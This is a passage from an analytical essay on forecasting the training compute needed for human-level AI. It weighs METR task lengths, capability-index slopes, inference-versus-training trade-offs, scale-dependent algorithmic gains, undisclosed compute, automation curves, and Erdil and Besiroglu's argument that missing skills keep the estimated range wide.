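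The pass mark matters just as much. In mid-2024 the best models had a 50% chance of producing minimally sufficient work on three-hour tasks. When Mertens and colleagues required average quality, the task length for a 50% chance fell to nine minutes. The models did not reach a 50% chance of producing superior work at any task length.

Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. Size is only a rough proxy for training compute, but the pattern suggests that better training improves performance on long tasks more than scaling alone does.

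The assignments were also easier than jobs in some ways. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the model didn't have to open files, use other software or go back and forth with colleagues. Erdil has long given test scores limited weight for a similar reason. In a 2025 podcast, he and Barnett discussed how much faster models had improved at mathematics than at carrying out plans. Erdil admitted that in the 2023 debate he had been too pessimistic about both mathematics and AI companies' revenue. He thought revenue was the more relevant surprise, and he had shortened his median estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job from about 40 years to 30.

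### Kokotajlo's four orders of magnitude, three years on

Counting steps on METR's scale requires the steps to be equally difficult, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that they aren't. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

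This matters for Kokotajlo's claim because GPT-4's task length was about 4 minutes, inside the flat stretch. Claude Opus 4.6 can do 12-hour tasks, which are 180 times as long. With the Llama and Qwen exponent, that increase corresponds to five orders of magnitude of effective compute. If going from 4 to 30 minutes took almost no extra ability, the remaining 24-fold increase corresponds to about three orders of magnitude.

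| How to measure progress since GPT-4 | Latest system | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | GPT-6 Astra | 1.7 |
| Raw compute, plus threefold yearly gains from algorithms | GPT-6 Astra | 3.3 |
| Capabilities Index, at 6.6 to 11 points per order | Claude Fable 5 | 3.3 to 5.5 |
| METR's task length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 5 |

Kokotajlo spoke of training FLOP, which suggests he meant raw compute. By that measure, the evidence so far supports his claim. Developers have used less than half of the four orders of magnitude, and models that could once do a few minutes of software work can now do a day's worth. His claim would still hold if the engineer he described required 200 times more compute than developers have used so far.

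Measured in effective compute, models have used up all or nearly all of the four orders of magnitude, but the evidence that AI can do the engineer's job is weak. The models that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 still fell short of its standard for an employee, although Epoch's work differs from engineering at OpenAI. Kokotajlo was much closer than anyone who thought GPT-4 was ten orders of magnitude short, but matching an engineer is easier than reaching human-level AI.

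### From a score to a compute requirement

The critics' extrapolation can be worked through with the index. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. Suppose that human level is 24 points higher, at about 186, which is the same as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that Fable 5 took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. At 9.2 points per order of magnitude of compute, human level is 2.6 orders away and R is about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The lowest slope and the bottom of Fable 5's interval give 10³¹·¹ FLOP, while the highest slope and the top of the interval give 10²⁸·⁹.

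An estimate accurate to within about one order of magnitude would be far more precise than a 14-order range, but nobody knows that human level is at a score of 186. The index has no maximum, and none of its scores corresponds to a human worker. The next table keeps Fable 5's score fixed and varies the number of steps.

| Steps of 24 points still needed | R at 11 points per order | R at 9.2 | R at 6.6 |
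|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁹·² | 10²⁹·⁶ | 10³⁰·⁶ |
| 2 | 10³¹·³ | 10³²·² | 10³⁴·² |
| 3 | 10³³·⁵ | 10³⁴·⁸ | 10³⁷·⁹ |
| 4 | 10³⁵·⁷ | 10³⁷·³ | 10⁴¹·⁵ |

The estimate of compute needed for human-level AI depends on how reliable the AI must be. In Epoch AI's examples, going from 20% to 80% on a benchmark takes 13 points if the benchmark is steep and 35 if it is shallow. On the same curves, going from 80% to 99% takes another 15 to 41 points, or 1.6 to 4.4 orders of magnitude of compute at the average slope. A forecaster who requires an AI worker to be 99% reliable could therefore estimate that it needs thousands of times more compute than one who accepts 80%, even if they agree about which tasks matter.

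Human ability isn't an obvious stopping point either. Erdil pointed out in the podcast that chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude of progress in compute and software combined to go from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. That is roughly two of the steps in the table.

METR's scale can't show how far away human level is, because its longest tasks take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks. It could level off again, which would bring human level closer, or rise unusually steeply.

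### Ten orders higher

For R to exceed 10³⁷ FLOP, human level would have to be at least 66 points above Fable 5 on the lowest slope and 110 on the highest. Sixty-six points is the distance between Fable 5 and LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in February 2023. Task length makes the gap look even larger. Ten more orders of magnitude of compute would multiply Opus 4.6's 12 hours by about 35,000, to more than 200 years of full-time work, and hardly any job includes a task that long. Critics can fairly ask what human-level work could require that such a model would still lack.

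Diminishing returns would weaken this argument. If each order of magnitude added half as many points from now on, ten of them would add only 33 to 55 points, or about 1.5 to 2.3 of the steps in the table. The levelling-off in the Llama data makes this a real possibility. However, Llama 3.1's developers increased the model's size without adding data, so the gains might have slowed less with a better balance between the two.

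The conclusion depends even more on how many steps remain. A forecaster who gives all twelve entries in the table equal weight gets a median of 10³⁴ FLOP and a 25% probability that R is above 10³⁷. The flat prior, updated only on the failure at 10²⁷, gave the same median and a 29% probability. Someone with no idea whether human level is one step away or four therefore learns almost nothing from knowing the slope. If the forecaster is sure that one or two steps are enough, the median falls to 10³¹ and no entry is above 10³⁷.

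The evidence up to 2026 favours fewer steps but does not exclude more. For example, weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on one, two, three and four steps give a median just under 10³² FLOP and a 13% chance that R is above 10³⁷, close to the strong-evidence case in the earlier example of updating. On these weights, the evidence from current models cuts the probability of the highest requirements by about half. To cut it much further, critics would have to show that the index covers the abilities that models still lack, because an ability that none of its benchmarks measure could need any amount of compute, whatever the slope.

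## Whether there is a single compute requirement

Human-level AI may not have a single compute requirement R, although the broad prior and the critics' extrapolation both assume one. Developers can also improve a model's performance by running it for longer, a better algorithm may save more computation at one scale than at another, and different jobs may have different thresholds. The first two complications probably move R by a few orders of magnitude at most over the range anyone has measured. The spread across jobs could be much larger.

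### Trading training for inference

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. It can find mistakes and try other approaches, so longer reasoning often gives a better answer. A developer can reach a given level of performance either by training a model with more compute or by letting a weaker one reason for longer.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, expresses the trade as

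equivalent training compute = C × i^(1/m)

where C is the training compute, i is the factor by which the developer increases inference compute, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of training. GATE puts m between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference is as capable as one trained with 10³¹.

A more recent measurement roughly agrees. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models in one band of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. Those token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4. The difference in inference compute may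 be smaller. If the models trained with more compute have three times as many parameters, each of their tokens takes three times as much computation, and the models trained with less need only about five times as much in total.

A model is trained once but uses compute for every answer it gives. Suppose that training with ten times the compute improves a model as much as letting it write answers 25 times as long. For a 100-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, whose answers normally run to a thousand tokens, the extra training uses less compute overall after about 1.2 billion answers, even if the better-trained model is three times as large. A popular chatbot soon gives that many answers, but a project to solve one research problem never will.

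The exchange rate varies greatly between tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
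| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software budget less than doubled, so the small gain there isn't surprising. The medical budget grew more than 600-fold, but this made almost no difference. A different set-up might have got better results from the models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. Still, extra inference lowers R only if it helps with the missing skill that needs the most training.

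Training and inference compute can also be traded for each other only up to a point. According to *GATE*, most individual techniques can shift one or two orders of magnitude between the two, and combinations rarely shift more than a few. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores eventually levelled off in every release period.

Allowing for extra inference compute changes the broad prior's estimates modestly. After the failure at 10²⁷ FLOP, this prior gave a 21% chance that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough. If a hundredfold increase in inference compute is worth one or two orders of magnitude of training compute, and nobody has tried it yet, the chance rises to between 29% and 36%. If developers have already tried it on today's models and fallen short, the chance is only 23% to 25%.

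Even within training, the effect of a FLOP can depend on the type of training. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Ord, estimates that reinforcement-learning compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI replied that the returns to reinforcement learning might be higher, since Ord's main estimate comes from two charts of one OpenAI model's results on a mathematics test. If Ord is even roughly right, two models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP each could differ a good deal in ability because their developers divided the compute differently between text prediction and reinforcement learning.

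A useful definition of R therefore needs a limit on inference, and the cost of paying a person to do the same work is a natural choice because it rises with the size of the task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) points out that inference costs are rising partly because models now take on larger tasks.

The first human-level systems may exceed this limit. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that they could use many orders of magnitude more compute than weaker systems, so developers could run fewer copies. But Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a system that cost 100 times a person's pay would become competitive in two to three years.

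### Algorithms that work better at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested Erdil's suggestion that important innovations work only at large scale. They removed well-known innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Yet in 2024 Anson Ho and others had estimated that better algorithms reduced it by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

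Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes using two designs, the Transformer behind today's chatbots and the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, gave a 352-fold reduction. A better balance between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

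This is good evidence for Erdil's claim as applied to the years before 2023. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and reasoning models came later. LSTMs might also do better at scale if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned Transformers.

If savings depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by 63% a year. Compared with Transformers that use all their parameters, they are always twice as efficient, so their relative efficiency doesn't grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy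 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That rate needn't apply to a model trained with a million times as much compute.

Scale dependence would also change the width of a prior when a forecaster converts it from one year's algorithms to another's. Suppose an improvement reduces a requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP tenfold, and the reduction factor doubles with each further order of magnitude in the requirement. A requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP then falls by 6.1 orders of magnitude, so a log-uniform prior from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ becomes one from 10²³ to about 10³⁴·⁹. The new prior is still log-uniform, but it spans about 12 orders of magnitude instead of 17, and each order gets 8.4% of the probability instead of 5.9%. A uniform multiplier would lower the range without changing its width. Nobody has measured such savings anywhere near 10⁴¹ FLOP, so forecasters can't rely on this narrowing,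 but they also can't assume that a range based on 2020 algorithms keeps its width when converted to 2026 algorithms.

Stating R for 2026 algorithms avoids that conversion but leaves some ambiguity. An innovation may look modest or even harmful in small experiments and prove valuable only in much larger runs. If such a method has already been published, it counts towards the lowest possible R even though no one knows its worth. Forecasting dates brings the problem back because it requires projecting algorithms beyond 2026. Ho and colleagues assume the same algorithmic gain at every scale in the method behind the Capabilities Index, and they left a direct test of that assumption to later work.

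### When developers don't publish their compute

Forecasters also need to know how much training compute current models used. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 systems released by August 2026 and found no training compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR task length.

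Even when developers disclose their chips and training time, outsiders often have to guess what fraction of the chips' peak speed the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs, so for a typical run, a guess within that range would throw off the compute estimate by less than a factor of two.

Epoch gives such an estimate a 90% range of a factor of three (half an order of magnitude) either way. It widens the range to a factor of ten when the published details are ambiguous, and to a factor of 31 when the hardware and training time are largely guesses, as they are for GPT-4. An estimate for a 2026 model with no disclosed details could plausibly be off by a factor of 31.

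The next table shows how errors of 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude would change the flat prior if developers thought they had used 10²⁷ FLOP without reaching human level.

| Compute actually used | Chance that the next three orders are enough | Chance that 10³⁰ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵·⁵ | 19% | 29% |
| 10²⁶·⁵ | 21% | 24% |
| 10²⁷ | 21% | 21% |
| 10²⁷·⁵ | 22% | 19% |
| 10²⁸·⁵ | 24% | 12% |

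A difference of half an order of magnitude hardly matters to someone whose range of possible compute requirements still spans fourteen orders, but it matters much more to a critic who measures progress between frontier models. The estimated increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is 1.7 orders, and an error of 1.5 orders in GPT-4's figure alone could make the true increase 0.2 or 3.2. Compute estimates based on test scores can't help, because they already assume a relationship between scores and compute. Epoch AI says analysts should exclude them when studying that relationship.

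These figures also leave out the computation that developers use before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final run takes less than half of the total. If so, counting all the computation would raise a model's figure by at least 0.3 orders of magnitude. The difference matters little as long as R and the models' figures count the same computation.

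### One threshold or many

So far, R has been the compute needed for everything that counts as human-level work. *GATE* instead orders all the tasks in the economy by the compute needed to automate them. It follows an earlier model by Davidson and resembles one by the economists Korinek and Suh. In all three models, AI trained with more compute can automate more complex tasks.

In GATE, T is the compute needed to automate every task, and Δ is the number of orders of magnitude between the start of rapid automation and T. If s is the share of tasks already automated at the start, the share at compute C within that interval is

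share = s + (1 − s) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ

If T = 10³⁵ FLOP, Δ = 10 and, for simplicity, s = 0, AI can do half of all tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP and 90% at 10³⁴. The tasks' thresholds span ten orders of magnitude, and would still do so if a forecaster knew this curve exactly. A log-uniform prior over T instead describes a forecaster's uncertainty about one number, which better evidence can remove.

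GATE uses a curve to represent how compute requirements vary across tasks. It treats uncertainty about that curve separately, in an optional part of the model where investors have uncertain beliefs about the curve and update them as automation proceeds.

Suppose a survey finds that AI trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can do 20% of tasks, and that s is still zero. Then T is 10²⁸·⁶ if Δ is 2, and 10³⁵ if Δ is 10. Someone who starts with the flat prior for T and thinks every value of Δ between 2 and 10 is equally likely should now put T between those two figures, with a median of about 10³²·⁸. Their range for T now spans 6.4 orders of magnitude, down from 14 before the survey.

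A second survey would narrow the estimate of T further. If AI trained with 10²⁸ FLOP can do 50% of tasks, Δ is 3.3 and T is 10²⁹·⁷. If it can do only 30%, Δ is 10 and T is 10³⁵. The share of tasks AI can do today can therefore be less informative about T than how quickly that share grows with compute.

These calculations depend on the straight line, which GATE uses for simplicity, though the model can use any other curve. If the last few tasks need far more compute than the rest, a survey of easier work won't reveal it. We could then know fairly well how much compute 90% of tasks need, but remain extremely uncertain about how much all of them need. If some tasks were impossible at any scale, T wouldn't exist.

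### Erdil's alternative

Erdil looks at inference rather than training. He expects AI work to overtake human work in economic importance around when the total compute of AI systems matches that of all human brains, which he puts at 10²⁵ FLOP per second. In 2025 he projected that chip prices twenty years later would let the world buy ten times that amount, 10²⁶ FLOP per second, for $10 trillion a year.

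Erdil reasons that AI loses its speed advantage on the tasks people do best. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches for information and writes reports, was less than ten times faster. Erdil also estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per Nvidia H100 chip's worth of computing power, close to the world's economic output per person. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as his figure for a brain.

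That match is less informative than it looks because the revenue figure divides the industry's income by all the world's AI chips, including those that companies use for training or their own research. It doesn't measure how much revenue a chip could generate if it were used full-time to do a person's job.

The supply of chips has grown much faster than Erdil's projection requires. Going from Nvidia's 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2024 to 10²⁶ in twenty years takes growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and tripled in 2025. At 3.3-fold growth, Nvidia's chips alone would match the computing power of all human brains by mid-2031. At 2.5-fold, the growth rate of quarterly sales reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, they would do so by mid-2033.

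The spending required could slow this growth. If computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, growing 3.3-fold each year requires annual spending to increase 2.2-fold. At that rate, annual spending would rise from the $100 billion that customers spent on Nvidia chips in 2024 to Erdil's $10 trillion in about six years. His date therefore depends heavily on how soon investment slows.

The compute requirement also depends on which brains are counted. Automating remote work shouldn't require matching the brains of every child, farmer and sleeping person. If one person in ten does such work for 40 hours a week, the equivalent computing power is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP per second, and growth of 3.3-fold a year would reach it by mid-2028. Erdil assumes the figure for the brain's computing power and does not derive it. Cotra used the same figure but assumed that an equally capable AI model would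 need ten times as much, which would delay the date by about two years at that growth rate.

Arithmetic speed may not be the right measure of compute, because AI chips often spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a new index that accounts for these delays. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

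Erdil's yardstick is more useful for estimating how widely companies could deploy AI than when AI will be able to do the work. Extra chips can run more copies of a model, but they won't add a skill that the model can't learn through its existing training or reach by thinking longer.

### Which priors still make sense

A log-uniform prior over T is well defined if the forecaster specifies the tasks, the required reliability, the year of the algorithms and the maximum cost of inference. For example, T could be the compute needed for the final training run of a model that can do all remote work as reliably as competent employees, using 2026 algorithms and with inference costing no more than their pay. A separate prior over the training compute needed for 90% of that work is equally legitimate and may be much narrower.

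Today's abilities depend on both T and Δ, so a forecaster using evidence about partial automation also needs a distribution for Δ or for the shape of the curve. A single range for "human-level AI" leaves that assumption unstated. A range in 2020 effective compute has a worse problem at its upper end, because converting that end to 2026 algorithms relies on savings that nobody has measured.

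## The argument that missing skills keep the range wide

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They agreed that models had improved quickly but expected full automation of remote work to take about two decades. They argued that workers need several broad abilities, that AI had acquired only some of them, and that each of those had taken a lot of compute to acquire. If they were right, test scores could keep rising while models remained far short of R, because R depends on the abilities that models still lack.

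### One ability per three orders of magnitude

Besiroglu estimated that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet. Grok 3's estimated training compute is nine orders of magnitude above AlexNet's. Over that period AI had gained perhaps three big abilities, or roughly one for every three orders of magnitude: playing complex games such as Go and Dota, using language well, and reasoning abstractly, which includes coding and mathematics.

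He then suggested three things remote work might still require: coherence over very long tasks, agency (the ability to pursue a goal independently), and full multimodal understanding (making sense of images and sound as well as text, as a person does). He thought developers could afford perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable share of world output.

Besiroglu didn't turn this into a probability, but a simple random process can. Suppose new abilities arrive at random, on average once per three orders of magnitude of training compute, and each arrival supplies one missing skill. The chance that x more orders are enough to supply r missing skills is then

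P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(r−1)/(r−1)!), where m = x/3

With three skills missing, the wait averages nine orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 3 × √3 ≈ 5.2.

| Missing skills | Average wait (orders) | Three orders are enough | Four orders are enough | More than ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63% | 74% | 4% |
| 2 | 6 | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| 3 | 9 | 8% | 15% | 35% |
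| 4 | 12 | 2% | 5% | 57% |

If three skills are still missing at 10²⁷ FLOP, the median of R is about 10³⁵, with an 80% range from 10³⁰ to 10⁴³. Success within the next three orders of magnitude is then less likely than under the flat prior, which gave it a 21% chance after the failure at 10²⁷. Someone who believes that exactly three skills are missing, and that they arrive at the historical rate, should therefore hold a wide prior with more weight on higher amounts of compute than a log-uniform prior has.

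The rate is uncertain because it comes from only three arrivals. A forecaster who doesn't know its scale can give the rate its own log-uniform prior and then update on three arrivals in nine orders of magnitude. The chance that four more orders are enough rises only from 15% to 17%, but the 80% range for the wait now runs from 3 to 27 orders, and much of that width comes from having so short a record.

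### Who decides what counts as one skill?

Dividing the skills differently from Besiroglu changes the forecast a great deal, even with the same nine orders of magnitude of past growth. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time. The table contains none of the five abilities that Erdil lists as standing out in 2025: question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Besiroglu counted two abilities for roughly the same period.

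| How to count | Past skills | Missing skills | Average wait (orders) | Four orders are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu's lists | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15% |
| Erdil's five past skills, Besiroglu's missing ones | 5 | 3 | 5.4 | 38% |
| Each of Besiroglu's skills split in two | 6 | 6 | 9 | 5% |
| Everything merged into one skill | 1 | 1 | 9 | 36% |

If a forecaster splits the list of skills AI has learned and the list of skills it still lacks equally finely, the average wait stays the same, but an early arrival becomes less likely because more skills have to be learned quickly. If they split only the list of learned skills, the average wait falls. Forecasters can easily do this by accident, because people can describe in detail what AI has learned, while "agency" is a single word for something nobody has yet broken into parts.

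The objection weakens the 15% figure but not the basic point. In every row, it is quite likely that four orders of magnitude won't be enough, and no row relies on an implausible list of missing skills. A critic who wants a much narrower range has to show that few skills are missing or that the missing ones need little compute.

### Moravec's paradox

The remaining skills could also take more compute to learn than the ones AI already has. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI tends to master things people find hard before things people find easy. Multiplying 100-digit numbers was among the first problems computers solved, though almost no one can do it in their head. A child can easily pick up a cup, but in 2025 Erdil pointed out that he couldn't ask Claude to do it.

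Besiroglu's explanation is that evolution has had little time to make brains good at advanced language, which may be only 100,000 years old, or at chess, which is much younger. Seeing, moving and pursuing goals are far older. If natural selection has refined the algorithms for those abilities over a very long time, engineers may need much more compute to match them.

The paradox also affects how much we can infer from a test score. People who win programming contests are usually good engineers, but the two skills are less closely linked in AI. Besiroglu's example was a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, which seemed to be the best model at contest problems in early 2025 but not the best at helping people write code.

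Patel objected that long-term planning also evolved recently, since animals rely mostly on instinct and planning is much of what sets humans apart. By the same logic, he argued, AI should learn it soon. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals. In his view, humans differ because language and culture let each person learn from far better data than an animal gets. He thought giving AI the abilities animals have might be enough for AGI.

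Neither of them could settle whether running a project from a computer is an old skill or a new one, and the paradox depends on that classification. It also predicts that science and mathematics come before everyday competence, but not how many orders of magnitude of compute separate them. The paradox is a good reason to keep a long upper tail for full automation of all labour, which includes nursing and plumbing. The case is weaker for remote work, because so much of it consists of recent, language-based skills, which should come early according to the paradox.

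### When the missing piece is an algorithm

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil gave a further reason for a wide range, which doesn't depend on counting skills. About two years before he wrote it, frontier training runs had passed the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs in thirty years. For most tasks, developers also had as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. Since they still couldn't build a human-level system, Erdil concluded that they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

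Erdil put an upper bound of 10⁴⁵ FLOP on the search that evolution needed to find that algorithm. Developers had already used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total, and he assumed that the compute their own search would take was equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude between that amount and 10⁴⁵. If their cumulative compute rose a thousandfold by 2030, it would cover three of the fifteen orders of magnitude above 10³⁰, for a 20% chance of success, or 16% if they started from 10²⁶. He suggested halving the 20% to allow for errors in the model, but argued that the final figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training and inference.

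Erdil's log-uniform prior is over all the compute used on the way to discovering better algorithms, whereas R is the compute for one training run with algorithms that already exist. On his account, R could be only 10²⁴ FLOP with an algorithm as good as the brain's, but enormous with the algorithms of 2026. Rising scores on today's tests are therefore weaker evidence against his prior than against a flat prior over R.

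In the 2023 debate *AI Timelines*, his doubts extended to the whole compute-based approach. He gave it about an even chance of capturing most of what mattered, which he considered high for any specific model of such an uncertain subject. He worried mainly that there was a consideration nobody had thought of. His example was the evolution anchor, which he had taken for a solid upper bound until he realised that it needed a correction. Observers can only exist on a planet where evolution produced them, so Earth may have been lucky. The correction turned out not to matter much, but he had initially missed it, and it could have mattered.

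Cotra thought Erdil should give the approach more weight because "more compute will help" covers everything from agents built out of language models to a rerun of evolution, and because AI had become interesting once compute became plentiful. Erdil replied that he expected more compute to make AI more interesting even if it could never lead to AGI. He thought the evidence was about equally likely either way, so it couldn't move him far from 50%.

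Suppose that if the approach is wrong, the next three orders of magnitude of compute will not produce human-level AI. A 50% chance that the approach is wrong then lowers the flat prior's 21% to 11%, and the 46% from the earlier strong-evidence example to 23%. Those are the largest reductions this doubt could justify, because more compute could still be enough even if a model misses something important.

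By late 2026 Erdil was emphasising a different disagreement. He said in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) that he differed from Kokotajlo mainly over software-only feedback, in which AI improves AI algorithms fast enough to accelerate progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. He had also brought his forecast of full automation forward considerably. Erdil is the best-known defender of the argument about missing skills, and he now relies on it less heavily, though he hasn't retracted it.

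### Abilities that cost almost nothing to add

Patel's best objection in 2025 was that the latest abilities had needed little extra compute. Turning a text predictor into ChatGPT took perhaps 1% more, and training models to reason also took a small fraction of the total. He asked why agency should be different. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP needed only another 1% to become a competent agent, R would rise by 0.004 orders of magnitude rather than three.

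Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks simple only once everything it builds on is in place. In 2015 a developer would first have needed tens of thousands of chips and trillions of tokens of text to give a model knowledge to reason with. The model would also have had to run fast enough to practise on long chains of thought and to be useful as a product. He expected agency to look simple in hindsight too, after years of work on whatever it turns out to depend on.

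Patel answered that the situation had changed because developers now had a base to build on. Erdil replied that people could have said the same of AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess without human examples. People were impressed and tried to apply its approach to mathematics and other areas, without much success.

Besiroglu's reply is right about the past. The compute used for the last step is a poor guide to the compute used for all the steps together, and his count reasonably assigns three orders of magnitude to each ability because developers had to scale up by that much. But the forecast is about the next step, and the past evidence on that is mixed. Language models turned out to be a good base for reasoning, while AlphaZero was a poor one for mathematics. Developers will have to find out by trying whether today's models are a good base for agency, and they have been trying since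 the interview.

Even additions that take little compute at first eventually take a lot. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that the length of software tasks AI could complete was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning used a sizeable fraction of compute. A developer who uses 1% of a run's compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold (1.7 orders of magnitude) by giving it half of the same run. After that, more reinforcement learning requires a larger run.

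### One cause behind several gaps

The missing skills may not all be separate. Besiroglu's first two, coherence over long tasks and agency, overlap so much that many people would treat them as one. Merging them leaves two missing skills, and at his rate the chance that four orders of magnitude are enough rises from 15% to 38%.

A shared cause behind the missing skills doesn't always help the critics, though. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram, who thinks AGI is probably close, Tsvi suspects that one deep gap lies behind many visible ones. Tsvi thinks people form most of their ideas for themselves, as a child works out what a chair is before learning the word, whereas language models mostly copy. On this view, a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas that evolution found through a long and rich search, and researchers have found few of them.

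Abram agreed that models were poor at novel tasks and needed far more data than people, but he thought scale and known techniques might fix both problems. Larger models generally learn more from each example. In the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, some designs reached the level of GPT-2.

If Abram is right, one improvement could close several gaps at once, and R may be fairly low. If Tsvi is right, closing them takes new ideas, and the algorithms of 2026 may not be enough with any amount of compute. Showing that the gaps have a common cause therefore shifts probability from the middle of the range towards both ends. In the earlier calculation, shared thresholds always raised the chance of early success, but only because every threshold was assumed to lie below 10⁴¹ FLOP.

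### What the count predicted for 2026

The 19 months after the interview allow a rough test of Besiroglu's rate of one new ability per three orders of magnitude of compute. In that time, the largest training run with a published estimate grew from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to just under 10²⁷, about a third of an order of magnitude. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the missing skills would arrive was 11%. Besiroglu also expressed the rate as one ability every three years, which gives a 41% chance. If one of the skills has clearly arrived, only the compute-based rate looks too pessimistic.

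If a 2026 model used 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute than the estimates suggest, the 11% would become 46%.

### Unfamiliar games

In *AI Timelines*, Erdil considered an AI trained on platform and adventure games that became decent at its first first-person shooter within an hour of play. He said that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards shorter timelines. Cotra leaned slightly towards thinking that such learning was more than a decade away. She expected systems that would be superb at the coding they had trained on but slow to pick up anything else, and she compared them to grizzly bears, which are born with instincts for catching salmon.

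By 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu had a more practical version, in which an AI would download a new game from Steam, an online game shop, and play it to the end without having seen any guides to it. Besiroglu said this would substantially change his view, and Erdil thought AI was still very far from it. Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red* showed why. The model could explain how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself.

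ARC-AGI-3 is the closest large test. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

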